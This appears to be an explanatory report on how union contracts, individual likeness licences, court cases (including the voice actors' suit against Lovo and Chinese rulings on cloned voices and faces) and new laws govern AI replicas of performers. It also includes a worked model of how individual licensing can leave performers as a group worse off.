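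| Training AI on performances | Notice and a meeting if the producer sells a license for certain systems | Only with the union's consent |

The current session fee for a day's work by the actress is $855.20, and a performance by her replica costs at least 1.5 times that, or $1,282.80. The advertiser does not owe the replica fee if her original pay already covered the work, but it still owes her the usual payments for showing the commercial.

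Under this contract, the advertiser must give the actress a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica, and blanket consent is not valid. She can agree in advance to later commercials, but only for the same advertiser and product line, and only if production starts within the original commercial's permitted period of use, normally 24 months. In the invented coffee commercial, she could approve versions with other prices, but that permission would not let the agency use her replica to advertise a bank's mortgages. The advertiser must eventually delete the replica and certify the deletion in writing.

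Suppose the coffee commercial also includes a barista, a speaking part that the agency generates with a synthetic face and voice. Because the actress appears on camera, the agency owes 1.5 session fees for the barista, benefit contributions on that sum and, where they apply, the standard use and holding fees. For a year on national cable and streaming platforms, this comes to about $25,000 if the use fees apply in full. Hiring an actor for the part would cost about $29,000, including benefit contributions at the standard 23.5 per cent. The money for the synthetic barista goes to the union's benefit funds, so no actor earns a wage for the part.

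The contract sets no price for a commercial in which no human appears on camera. The advertiser only has to bargain in good faith over a contribution, so the price is least certain when AI replaces the whole cast. The ban on using synthetic performers to save money also applies to these commercials, but enforcing it requires proof of that motive. The payment for breaking the ban equals what a performer would have earned, so D equals W in the formula above. The advertiser therefore gains on average by breaking the ban unless the union is certain to win.

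An agency that puts an actor's name, photograph or recording into a prompt to create a synthetic performer must also get that actor's consent and pay at least one session fee. Actors would struggle to discover this use from the finished picture if the face no longer looked like theirs. When its board approved the deal, SAG-AFTRA quoted Crabtree-Ireland as saying the contract put "rules and a price tag on digital replica use".

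The union's 2025 video game agreement covers voice actors and performers in motion-capture suits. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, it distinguishes vocal replicas, visual replicas and replicas made independently, for example by prompting a model with a performer's name. It requires informed consent, and a ticked box or blanket permission is not enough.

Developers pay for a vocal replica by the number of lines they generate, with about ten words to a line. A studio that generates 6,000 words for a shopkeeper who chats with players owes the actor for about 600 lines. A performer who only does physical work, such as stunts, earns nothing from that rate. The agreement has other payment rules for visual replicas, but they are worth much less to a motion capture performer whose movements drive a figure that doesn't count as that performer's replica.

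Old recordings were a major dispute in the talks. According to a comparison that SAG-AFTRA (2025) published in March, the union wanted protection for any performance, regardless of when or where it was recorded, while the employers' draft covered only work recorded after the new agreement took effect. Game companies own years of voice recordings and captured movement, so a rule covering only new sessions would leave them plenty of unprotected material.

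### Britain's vote on refusing scans

In December 2025 Equity, the British performers' union, asked the actors, stunt performers and dancers covered by its main film and television agreements whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure better AI terms. Televisual reports that 99 per cent said yes on a turnout of 75 per cent. About 7,700 people were eligible, so roughly 5,700 of them, or 74 per cent, voted yes.

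The vote was only indicative and gave members no legal protection if they refused a scan. They could vote yes without risking the job they might lose by refusing on a film set. The result is therefore good evidence of how strongly performers felt, but weaker evidence of how many would have refused. Refusing scans is also becoming less effective as leverage, because producers can build replicas from existing footage.

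In negotiations with Pact, which represents most British film and television producers, Equity wanted producers, content owners and other companies to get performers' informed consent before using their data to train AI. Pact replied that such agreements are difficult when the future is so uncertain, according to Screen Daily. Hollywood studios made a similar argument against the "Tilly tax". Televisual reported before the ballot that Equity had asked why performers should agree to a scan at all if producers could not promise that nobody would use the performers' likeness and work without consent.

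Pact improved its offer after the vote. BroadwayWorld (2026) reports that Equity resumed negotiations in January but threatened a formal ballot on industrial action if the terms were still too weak. When SAG-AFTRA's members ratified their deal in June, Equity said it would "accept no less than the global industry standard on AI protections", according to the law firm Wiggin.

In November 2026 the two sides presented a three-year offer, which Equity recommended to its members. C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reports that the union calls the offer's AI terms the first collective AI terms in British film and television. Creamer (2026), in *Equity secures AI protections for performers*, describes them as protections over a performer's digital likeness and safeguards that put human creativity first. He does not mention a ban on blanket consent or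 a rule on AI training, which was the main point of conflict a year earlier.

The rest of the offer is more specific. Minimum fees would rise by 24.1 per cent over three years for films with budgets above £50 million, including 17 per cent in the first year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026). Television fees would rise by 9 per cent. Casting directors would have to give actors at least 72 hours to record an audition at home. Performers who cared only about AI therefore had to vote on a package that also included a large pay rise. The ballot closed at noon on 30 November, and the terms take effect only if members accepted them.

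### Training as a separate permission

Permission to make a replica does not settle whether a company can train a general video model on the same footage. Rules on replicas don't cover performers nobody can identify in the model's output, so those performers need a separate rule on training to get any control or pay.

The 2023 film agreement did not prohibit studios from training AI on performances, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023). *Actors Reach Accord on AI*, a summary from the same period, said that studios had to pay actors for such training. The 2026 terms cast doubt on that claim. They require a producer that sells a license for AI training to notify the union and, on request, meet to discuss the license, "including remuneration, if any". The phrase "if any" suggests that actors did not already have a right to payment.

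Even this duty applies only when the buyer is an unaffiliated company, the producer receives compensation, and the purpose is to train a commercial AI system available to the public. Netflix bought the AI company InterPositive in March, so this clause would not require Netflix to notify the union if it trained InterPositive's internal tools on its own series.

Hollywood's writers and directors negotiated similar terms. Their 2026 agreements also require disclosure when studios license covered work for AI training, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*. RedShark News notes that studios do not have to pay writers when an AI model is trained on their scripts. The commercials contract is stricter, since producers need the union's consent before they train a generative model on performances.

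A dubbing actor who alone refuses a clause allowing AI training on their voice can lose the role to someone who signs it, as the changes of voice actor in Netflix's German dubs suggest. A company cannot replace a union in the same way, but the union may accept a deal that some of its members dislike. A signed clause proves only that the company has permission to train a model, not that it has done so.

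### Who has no claim under these contracts

Non-union performers have to negotiate their own terms. Many commercials hire them on a buyout, so the advertiser may owe nothing for a replica beyond what the contract requires. SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to let anyone use their replicas in non-union work, which leaves that market to performers with less protection.

Even union members have less protection in micro-dramas, the format in which Chinese producers switched to AI within months. If a Hollywood studio makes one now, pay is negotiable and many of the usual terms do not apply. The 2026 agreement lets the union ask for talks once a studio produces them on more than an experimental basis. If the talks fail, the union may only publish advice for performers who negotiate individually.

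Ray (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*, reports that voice actors in American television animation have their own agreements, which members ratified in October. The agreements expand protections against AI, according to Lang (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*. Most dubbing artists work in other countries, outside the American contracts. The new dubbing rule gives the decision to the actor on screen, so if an American star agrees to appear in German with a cloned voice, the German actor who has dubbed the star for twenty years cannot object under that rule.

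Crew members who have a union negotiate separately from the actors. Under the 2026 directors' agreement, employers pay for a training program to help directors adapt to AI. Camera operators get nothing from that program or from the payments for replicas. The actors' contracts make it more expensive to replace performers, which gives producers more reason to save money on everyone else. Many VFX artists work for outside companies, often in other countries, and aren't covered by any agreement between a Hollywood union and the studios.

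## Likeness licences, court cases and laws

Performers without a union contract license their faces and voices individually, and prices vary widely. A casting director offered the actress Dai Zongqi 500 yuan (about $75) for a year's use of her face in AI micro-dramas (Tang, 2026, *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*). According to Royle, the American voice artist Victoria Lynn Carroll earns over $4,500 a month from two clones of her voice, which over a year would be about 700 times what Dai was offered.

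Dai, who is 33, works for a large production house in Hengdian. Until recently she could choose her own scripts, but she had gone weeks without a booking when the offer came.

### What a licence covers

| Licence | Payment | Duration | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's offer | 500 yuan | One year | AI micro-dramas |
| Unknown face | 500–1,500 yuan | One project | One production, non-exclusive |
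| Minor actor or influencer | 3,000–5,000 yuan | One project | One production, non-exclusive |
| Fifty faces bought together | 10,000 yuan, or 200 yuan each | Perpetual | One drama |
| Joey Wang, a retired film star | Reportedly a seven-figure sum | Three years | A video game, with her face as it was in her 20s and 30s |
| Carroll | Commission for each use | – | Spoken answers in AI apps |

Carroll told Royle that her ordinary work had declined and that the commissions made up for it. Much of what her clones do is new work, because nobody would hire an actor to read out every answer in an app. A face in a micro-drama is more likely to replace an actor on a set.

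An exclusive licence should cost more than a non-exclusive one, because the actor can't license their face to other producers. However, Liu, a Shanghai casting agent, told Tang that established actors get fewer real roles the more they license their faces.

The wording of a licence can matter more than the price. A lawyer in Guangzhou warned Tang that one vague clause can make a face permanently available for any purpose. He recommends setting the scope, duration and context in writing, and banning uses such as pornography and false advertising. Few actors at the bottom of the industry can insist on such terms. When Dai asked for more time to review a standard agreement, the director refused.

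Presenter avatars usually involve two agreements. The performer licenses her face or voice to the avatar company, which then licenses it to its customers. Services such as Synthesia and HeyGen ask a person to record a statement of consent before they build a custom avatar, but the recording doesn't show whether the terms were good. A performer who licenses her likeness for a stock presenter, which any subscriber can use, cannot know in advance who will write her lines. The voice company Lovo gave paying subscribers full commercial rights to the speech they generated, including for advertising and audiobooks. A performer who rules out political advertising must make sure that the company imposes the same limit on its customers.

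Withdrawing a likeness is difficult even if the contract allows it. A company that deletes an avatar from its menu can't recall the videos customers have already published, and a model trained on the recordings may retain some information from them. Equity failed to win safeguards on deleting replicas in its recent deal with producers, according to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026).

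### When individual consent harms the group

Each of these licences may benefit the person who signs it and still leave performers as a group worse off. The argument has four premises:

1. A performer gains by licensing, because her refusal alone would not stop producers from using AI.
2. Each licence adds to the supply of cheap faces or voices, which reduces the work or pay available to everyone.
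3. Performers who refuse to license suffer that loss too, but receive no fee.
4. The total loss is greater than the total fees.

If all four are true, performers would be better off if none of them licensed, yet each has a reason to do so.

Let f be the fee, n the number of performers and d the income that each of them loses because of one more licence. One performer who licenses gains f − d. If everyone licenses, each ends up with f − n · d. The problem arises when:

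d < f < n · d

Suppose there are 100 performers, the fee is 500 yuan and each licence costs every performer 20 yuan a year in lost work. The actress's income then changes as follows:

| Her choice | Nobody else licenses | The other 99 license |
|---|---|---|
| She licenses | +480 yuan | −1,500 yuan |
| She refuses | 0 | −1,980 yuan |

Whatever the others do, she is 480 yuan better off licensing, but if they all reason this way, each loses 1,500 yuan, even though nobody has deceived or forced them. Liu's advice to newcomers, "Sell first, earn first", produces this result, and Liu expects prices to drop once the market has enough faces. Dai compares it to a vegetable market where sellers keep undercutting one another.

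The real effect may also level off as more performers license their faces. If fifty faces are enough to cast every series, further licences do little extra damage, and a boycott by half the performers would achieve nothing.

The claim that licences reduce filmed work is the least certain. A producer who worked with contracts like Dai's can also generate a face that belongs to nobody. If such a face works equally well, refusing a licence saves no live role, so d is close to zero and the fee is a gain. Prices in China partly support this objection. Yang, an actress turned producer, works at a production company that spends only 10,000 to 20,000 yuan on the entire cast of some filmed series. Fifty licensed faces cost 10,000 yuan, so at these prices producers switch to AI mainly to save on crews, sets and shooting days.

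Defenders of free contract can also argue that an adult should decide what happens to her own face. A ban would take money from an extra who needs it to protect actors who already have better work. It would also stop Joey Wang from earning money from a likeness of her younger self. An actor who accepts a lower day rate also hurts her competitors, but people generally don't consider that wrong.

Minimum wages and union rates exist because many people object to that kind of competition when workers have little bargaining power. Consent is also less convincing when an actor who refuses loses an ordinary acting job. The June letter about child voice actors, openletter.earth's *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026), complains that a studio refused to remove its AI clause and took a "take it or leave it" attitude.

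A minimum price is a compromise between a ban and an open market. In the example, a fee of 2,000 yuan would cover each performer's loss even if all 100 licensed their likenesses. Bournemouth University's *Policy Recommendations* proposes a British code of practice based on collective licensing, in which performers could negotiate such terms together. But a minimum price works only if producers cannot avoid it by generating unlicensed faces.

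To decide between the two sides, researchers would need to know what producers do when licences become expensive or unavailable. The collective argument gains support if producers hire more actors. If they instead generate faces that belong to nobody, licensing was not the reason actors lost work. Researchers could also track live bookings for actors at the same agency, comparing those who license their likenesses with those who refuse, before and after licensing begins. This would show whether licensing harms the actors who do it, but it would miss any loss that affects both groups equally. To measure that loss, researchers would need to compare markets or types of role with different amounts of licensing.

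### Two voice actors against Lovo

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, voice actors in New York, sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr. An anonymous buyer paid Lehrman $1,200 in 2020 and promised to use his recordings only for internal, academic research. Another had paid Sage $400 after telling her that the recordings were test scripts for radio advertisements and would stay within the company. According to the actors' complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo.

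The actors later heard a podcast whose synthetic narrator sounded like Lehrman. They found that Lovo was selling his voice as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Lovo replied to their lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices.

The actors sued Lovo in May 2024. In July 2025, the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) decided in *Opinion and Order* which claims could continue. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so he did not decide whether Lovo had done what they alleged.

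| Main claims against Lovo | Decision in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| It broke its promises about how it would use the recordings | Could continue |
| It used their voices commercially without written consent | Could continue under New York law |
| It played part of Sage's original recording in its publicity | Could continue under copyright law |
| The clones' speech infringed copyright in the recordings | Dismissed |
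| Training its software on the recordings infringed copyright | Dismissed, but the actors could file a fuller version |

American copyright law protects a recording but not the voice in it. A clone that speaks new words in Lehrman's voice imitates his recording without copying it, so Oetken rejected the copyright claim over the clone. He also rejected the claim about training, because the complaint lacked even a basic explanation of what training is.

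New York's Civil Rights Law was more useful to the actors. It requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name, picture or voice for advertising or trade, and Oetken held that this covers voice clones. Lovo could not avoid the law by giving the voices invented names. People normally have only a year after first publication to sue, but Oetken accepted that each newly generated clip might restart that period, so a company might not escape liability just because it had sold a clone for a year without being sued.

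The actors may still receive little. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) shows that the company filed for liquidation on 27 May 2026. Oetken paused the case the next day, before a hearing on another motion to dismiss the lawsuit. Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lehrman and Sage also sued on behalf of other voice actors, and Lovo claimed to have built its software from thousands of voices. If 1,000 people shared the assets left after the listed liabilities, each would get about $227, before legal costs. The July 2025 ruling helps other voice actors argue similar cases, but no court has decided whether Lovo owes Lehrman and Sage anything.

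### Chinese rulings on voices and faces

A voice artist named Yin won a similar dispute in Beijing in April 2024. WIPO (2025), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, lists the case as *Yin v Company A and Others*. Yin had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software company. The software company turned them into a synthetic voice, which an app then offered to its users. The media company owned the copyright in the recordings, but the Beijing Internet Court held that this did not give it the right to let others clone her voice. The court awarded Yin 250,000 yuan.

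China's top court later designated the ruling a "typical" case, which guides other judges but does not bind them. According to the National Law Review, the ruling protects an AI voice if people can identify it by its tone, intonation and pronunciation.

The same court has since applied a similar test to a face. According to China Daily (2026), an actress sued over a 44-episode micro-drama after viewers thought she was in it. The production company argued that the resemblance was a coincidence and that it had entered no prompts about her. But it could not demonstrate how it had made the character because of technical problems, and the court found face-swapping in two segments. The distributor argued that it had only bought the rights to show the series. Judge Zhao Qi ruled against both companies. The court disclosed the case on 23 March 2026.

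Resonate's *Are China's Viral AI Microdramas Helping or Hurting Film?* explains that although the face was not a perfect copy, it was enough for infringement that the public could recognize a specific person. It also quotes a lawyer who says that even "technical coincidence" can infringe. That gives producers a reason to buy licences they do not strictly need, because a 200-yuan licence is evidence of where a face came from.

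To win a likeness case, a claimant must first identify someone to sue, which can be difficult. The model Christine Li says that *The Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI micro-drama on ByteDance's Hongguo app, used her likeness without consent. AFP contacted two companies connected with the series and got no reply. Li's lawyer said that producers can hide behind temporary companies, and some allegedly use servers abroad.

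Platforms can act faster than courts. A blogger who posts about traditional Chinese dress found that a villain in an AI series was based on his photos. The platform Hongguo then removed the series and barred its producer from uploading new ones for 15 days, a mild penalty for a producer who can make a series in a week. Hongguo says it has since reviewed 15,000 works for improper use of AI and acted against 670, or 4.5 per cent.

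### Faces that belong to nobody in particular

These rulings depend on recognition, so they give little protection to people whose faces a model has blended. A rough calculation shows how quickly a resemblance fades. Suppose software mixes n unrelated faces equally, and a face-recognition network describes the result as the average of the originals. The cosine similarity to each original is then about:

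similarity = 1 / √n

The similarity a network calculates between a blended face and each source face is 0.71 for a blend of two faces, 0.32 for ten and 0.10 for a hundred. Courts consider whether people recognize someone rather than this score, but few viewers would recognize one of a hundred extras in the blend. Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, reports that under Chinese law, too, the more features a producer blends, the harder it is for anyone to prove that the producer took their face.

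American law has a similar gap. In 2018, New York's highest court accepted that a computer-generated figure can count as someone's portrait, but it rejected Lindsay Lohan's claim over a video game character because the character was a generic young woman. In the Lovo case, Lehrman and Sage stressed that their voice clones were direct copies, not composites. Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch, which suggests that a blended voice would be harder to challenge.

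Some AI figures remind some viewers of a star without clearly copying one. The Chinese company Youhug Media presented two AI actors whom many people thought resembled Zhai Zilu and Zhao Jinmai. Lawyers quoted in the Chinese press saw a possible infringement, but no court had ruled at the time, according to OECD's *AI Disrupts Chinese Film Industry* (2026). A court would have to decide how many viewers must see the resemblance, and whether they would have seen it without reading about it online.

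Data protection law offers another approach because it covers what a company does with a person's data, not only how the result looks. In a 2024 case, a Beijing court found that a face-swapping app had used the plaintiff's video. The court rejected her claim about her portrait but held that the app had infringed her rights over personal information (Global Times, *Beijing court rules 'face-swapping' app infringed on personal information*, 2024). An extra whose scan went into a blended crowd might make the same argument if she could prove that the company had processed it.

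To find that proof, the union Equity wants to coordinate mass requests in which members ask technology and entertainment companies what data they hold on them, according to Digital Watch's *UK actors’ union demands rights as AI uses performers’ likenesses without consent*. These requests could uncover stored scans and recordings, but they are less likely to reveal how much one performer's data influenced a particular generated face.

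### Laws on permission and disclosure

| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Permission to use a living person's likeness or voice in advertising or trade | In force |
| California's AB 2602 | Limits on vague contracts for replicas | In force since January 2025 |
| California's AB 1836 | Permission to use replicas of dead performers | In force since January 2025 |
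| New York's synthetic performer law | Disclosure in advertisements | In force since June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclosure of deepfakes and marking of AI output | Start date of 2 August 2026 in the original Act |
| NO FAKES Act, United States | Permission to make or share replicas | Bill before Congress |
| Denmark's likeness proposal | Permission to share realistic imitations | Planned start on 31 March 2026 |
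| Equity's personality rights, Britain | Permission to make replicas | Proposal by the union |

None of these sets a minimum payment. A right to refuse lets a performer ask for money, but the price still depends on how easily the producer can find someone else.

California's AB 2602 cancels a replica clause only if the replica would do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer. If the actress in the invented coffee commercial had no union or lawyer and signed away her replica for "any purpose", the agency could not enforce that clause to make new performances. If the contract instead specified coffee commercials for five years at a fee of $100, this law would not help her. Another California law, AB 1836, requires permission from a dead performer's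 estate for most replicas in films and recordings, with damages of at least $10,000 for violations.

**New York** requires advertisers to conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer if they know their advertisement contains one. The law covers figures that viewers cannot recognize as a real performer, so it applies to the synthetic barista in the coffee commercial but not to a replica of the actress. It exempts audio advertisements and AI that only translates a human performer's speech. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Generating a commercial saves about $38,000, by Accetturo's figures for the Kalshi spot, so the fine alone is a weak deterrent, especially if a label makes viewers less likely to click.

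The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. Those who publish a deepfake must tell people that it is artificial. For obviously creative or fictional works, they can do this without spoiling the viewing, such as with a notice in the credits. The Act defines a deepfake as something that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appears authentic. A synthetic performer who resembles no real person may therefore fall outside the duty to tell viewers, though the software's provider would still have to mark the file. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add these marks.

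**Bills and proposals.** The NO FAKES Act would create a national American right over replicas of a person's voice and appearance. Its 2025 text limits an adult's licence to ten years, which would rule out perpetual licences such as those sold in China. It was still a bill in June 2026, when a letter from SAG-AFTRA members urging Congress to pass it drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The head of the talent agency CAA was still calling for it in November. Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights* says the Danish proposal would let people own copyright in their face, body and voice. The proposal had a planned start date, but that does not establish that it became law.

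### Equity's call for personality rights

Britain has no specific right that protects a person's likeness (Ashfords, *AI, copyright and digital replicas*, 2026). In November 2026, actors including Judi Dench, Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet signed an open letter from Equity asking the government to create one. The letter had more than 6,000 signatures by the end of the month (Bryant, *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, 2026).

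Some legal protections already exist, although Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers* claims that "there are no protections in place". Making or sharing fake intimate images without consent is illegal, and the media lawyer John Enser said that cloning an actor's voice probably infringes somebody's intellectual property. But the owner may be a film studio rather than the actor, in which case the actor could not object if the studio approved the clone. Yin avoided this problem in Beijing because the court treated her rights in her voice as separate from the copyright in her recordings.

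Under Equity's plan, professional performers could license their likeness for agreed uses and periods, much as an author licenses a book. Anyone, including politicians and members of the public, could object to unauthorized replicas. The rights would cover mannerisms and movement as well as face and voice. This could help stunt performers whose falls are used to animate another figure, since most replica rules don't cover them. They would still have to show that the movement was theirs, which could be hard because many falls look alike.

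The government agrees the law is outdated, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, and has promised to start a consultation on replicas before the end of 2026. The law firm Wiggin reports that one option is a "digital replica or personality right". Ministers also want to protect "legitimate innovation", so the result could be much narrower than what Equity wants.

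Even the broadest version would not protect jobs by itself. A dubbing actor could stop a studio from cloning her voice, but not from replacing her with a licensed clone of another actor's voice. Duke University notes that intellectual property rights may keep some production workers' creations out of AI training, but do not protect those workers from replacement.
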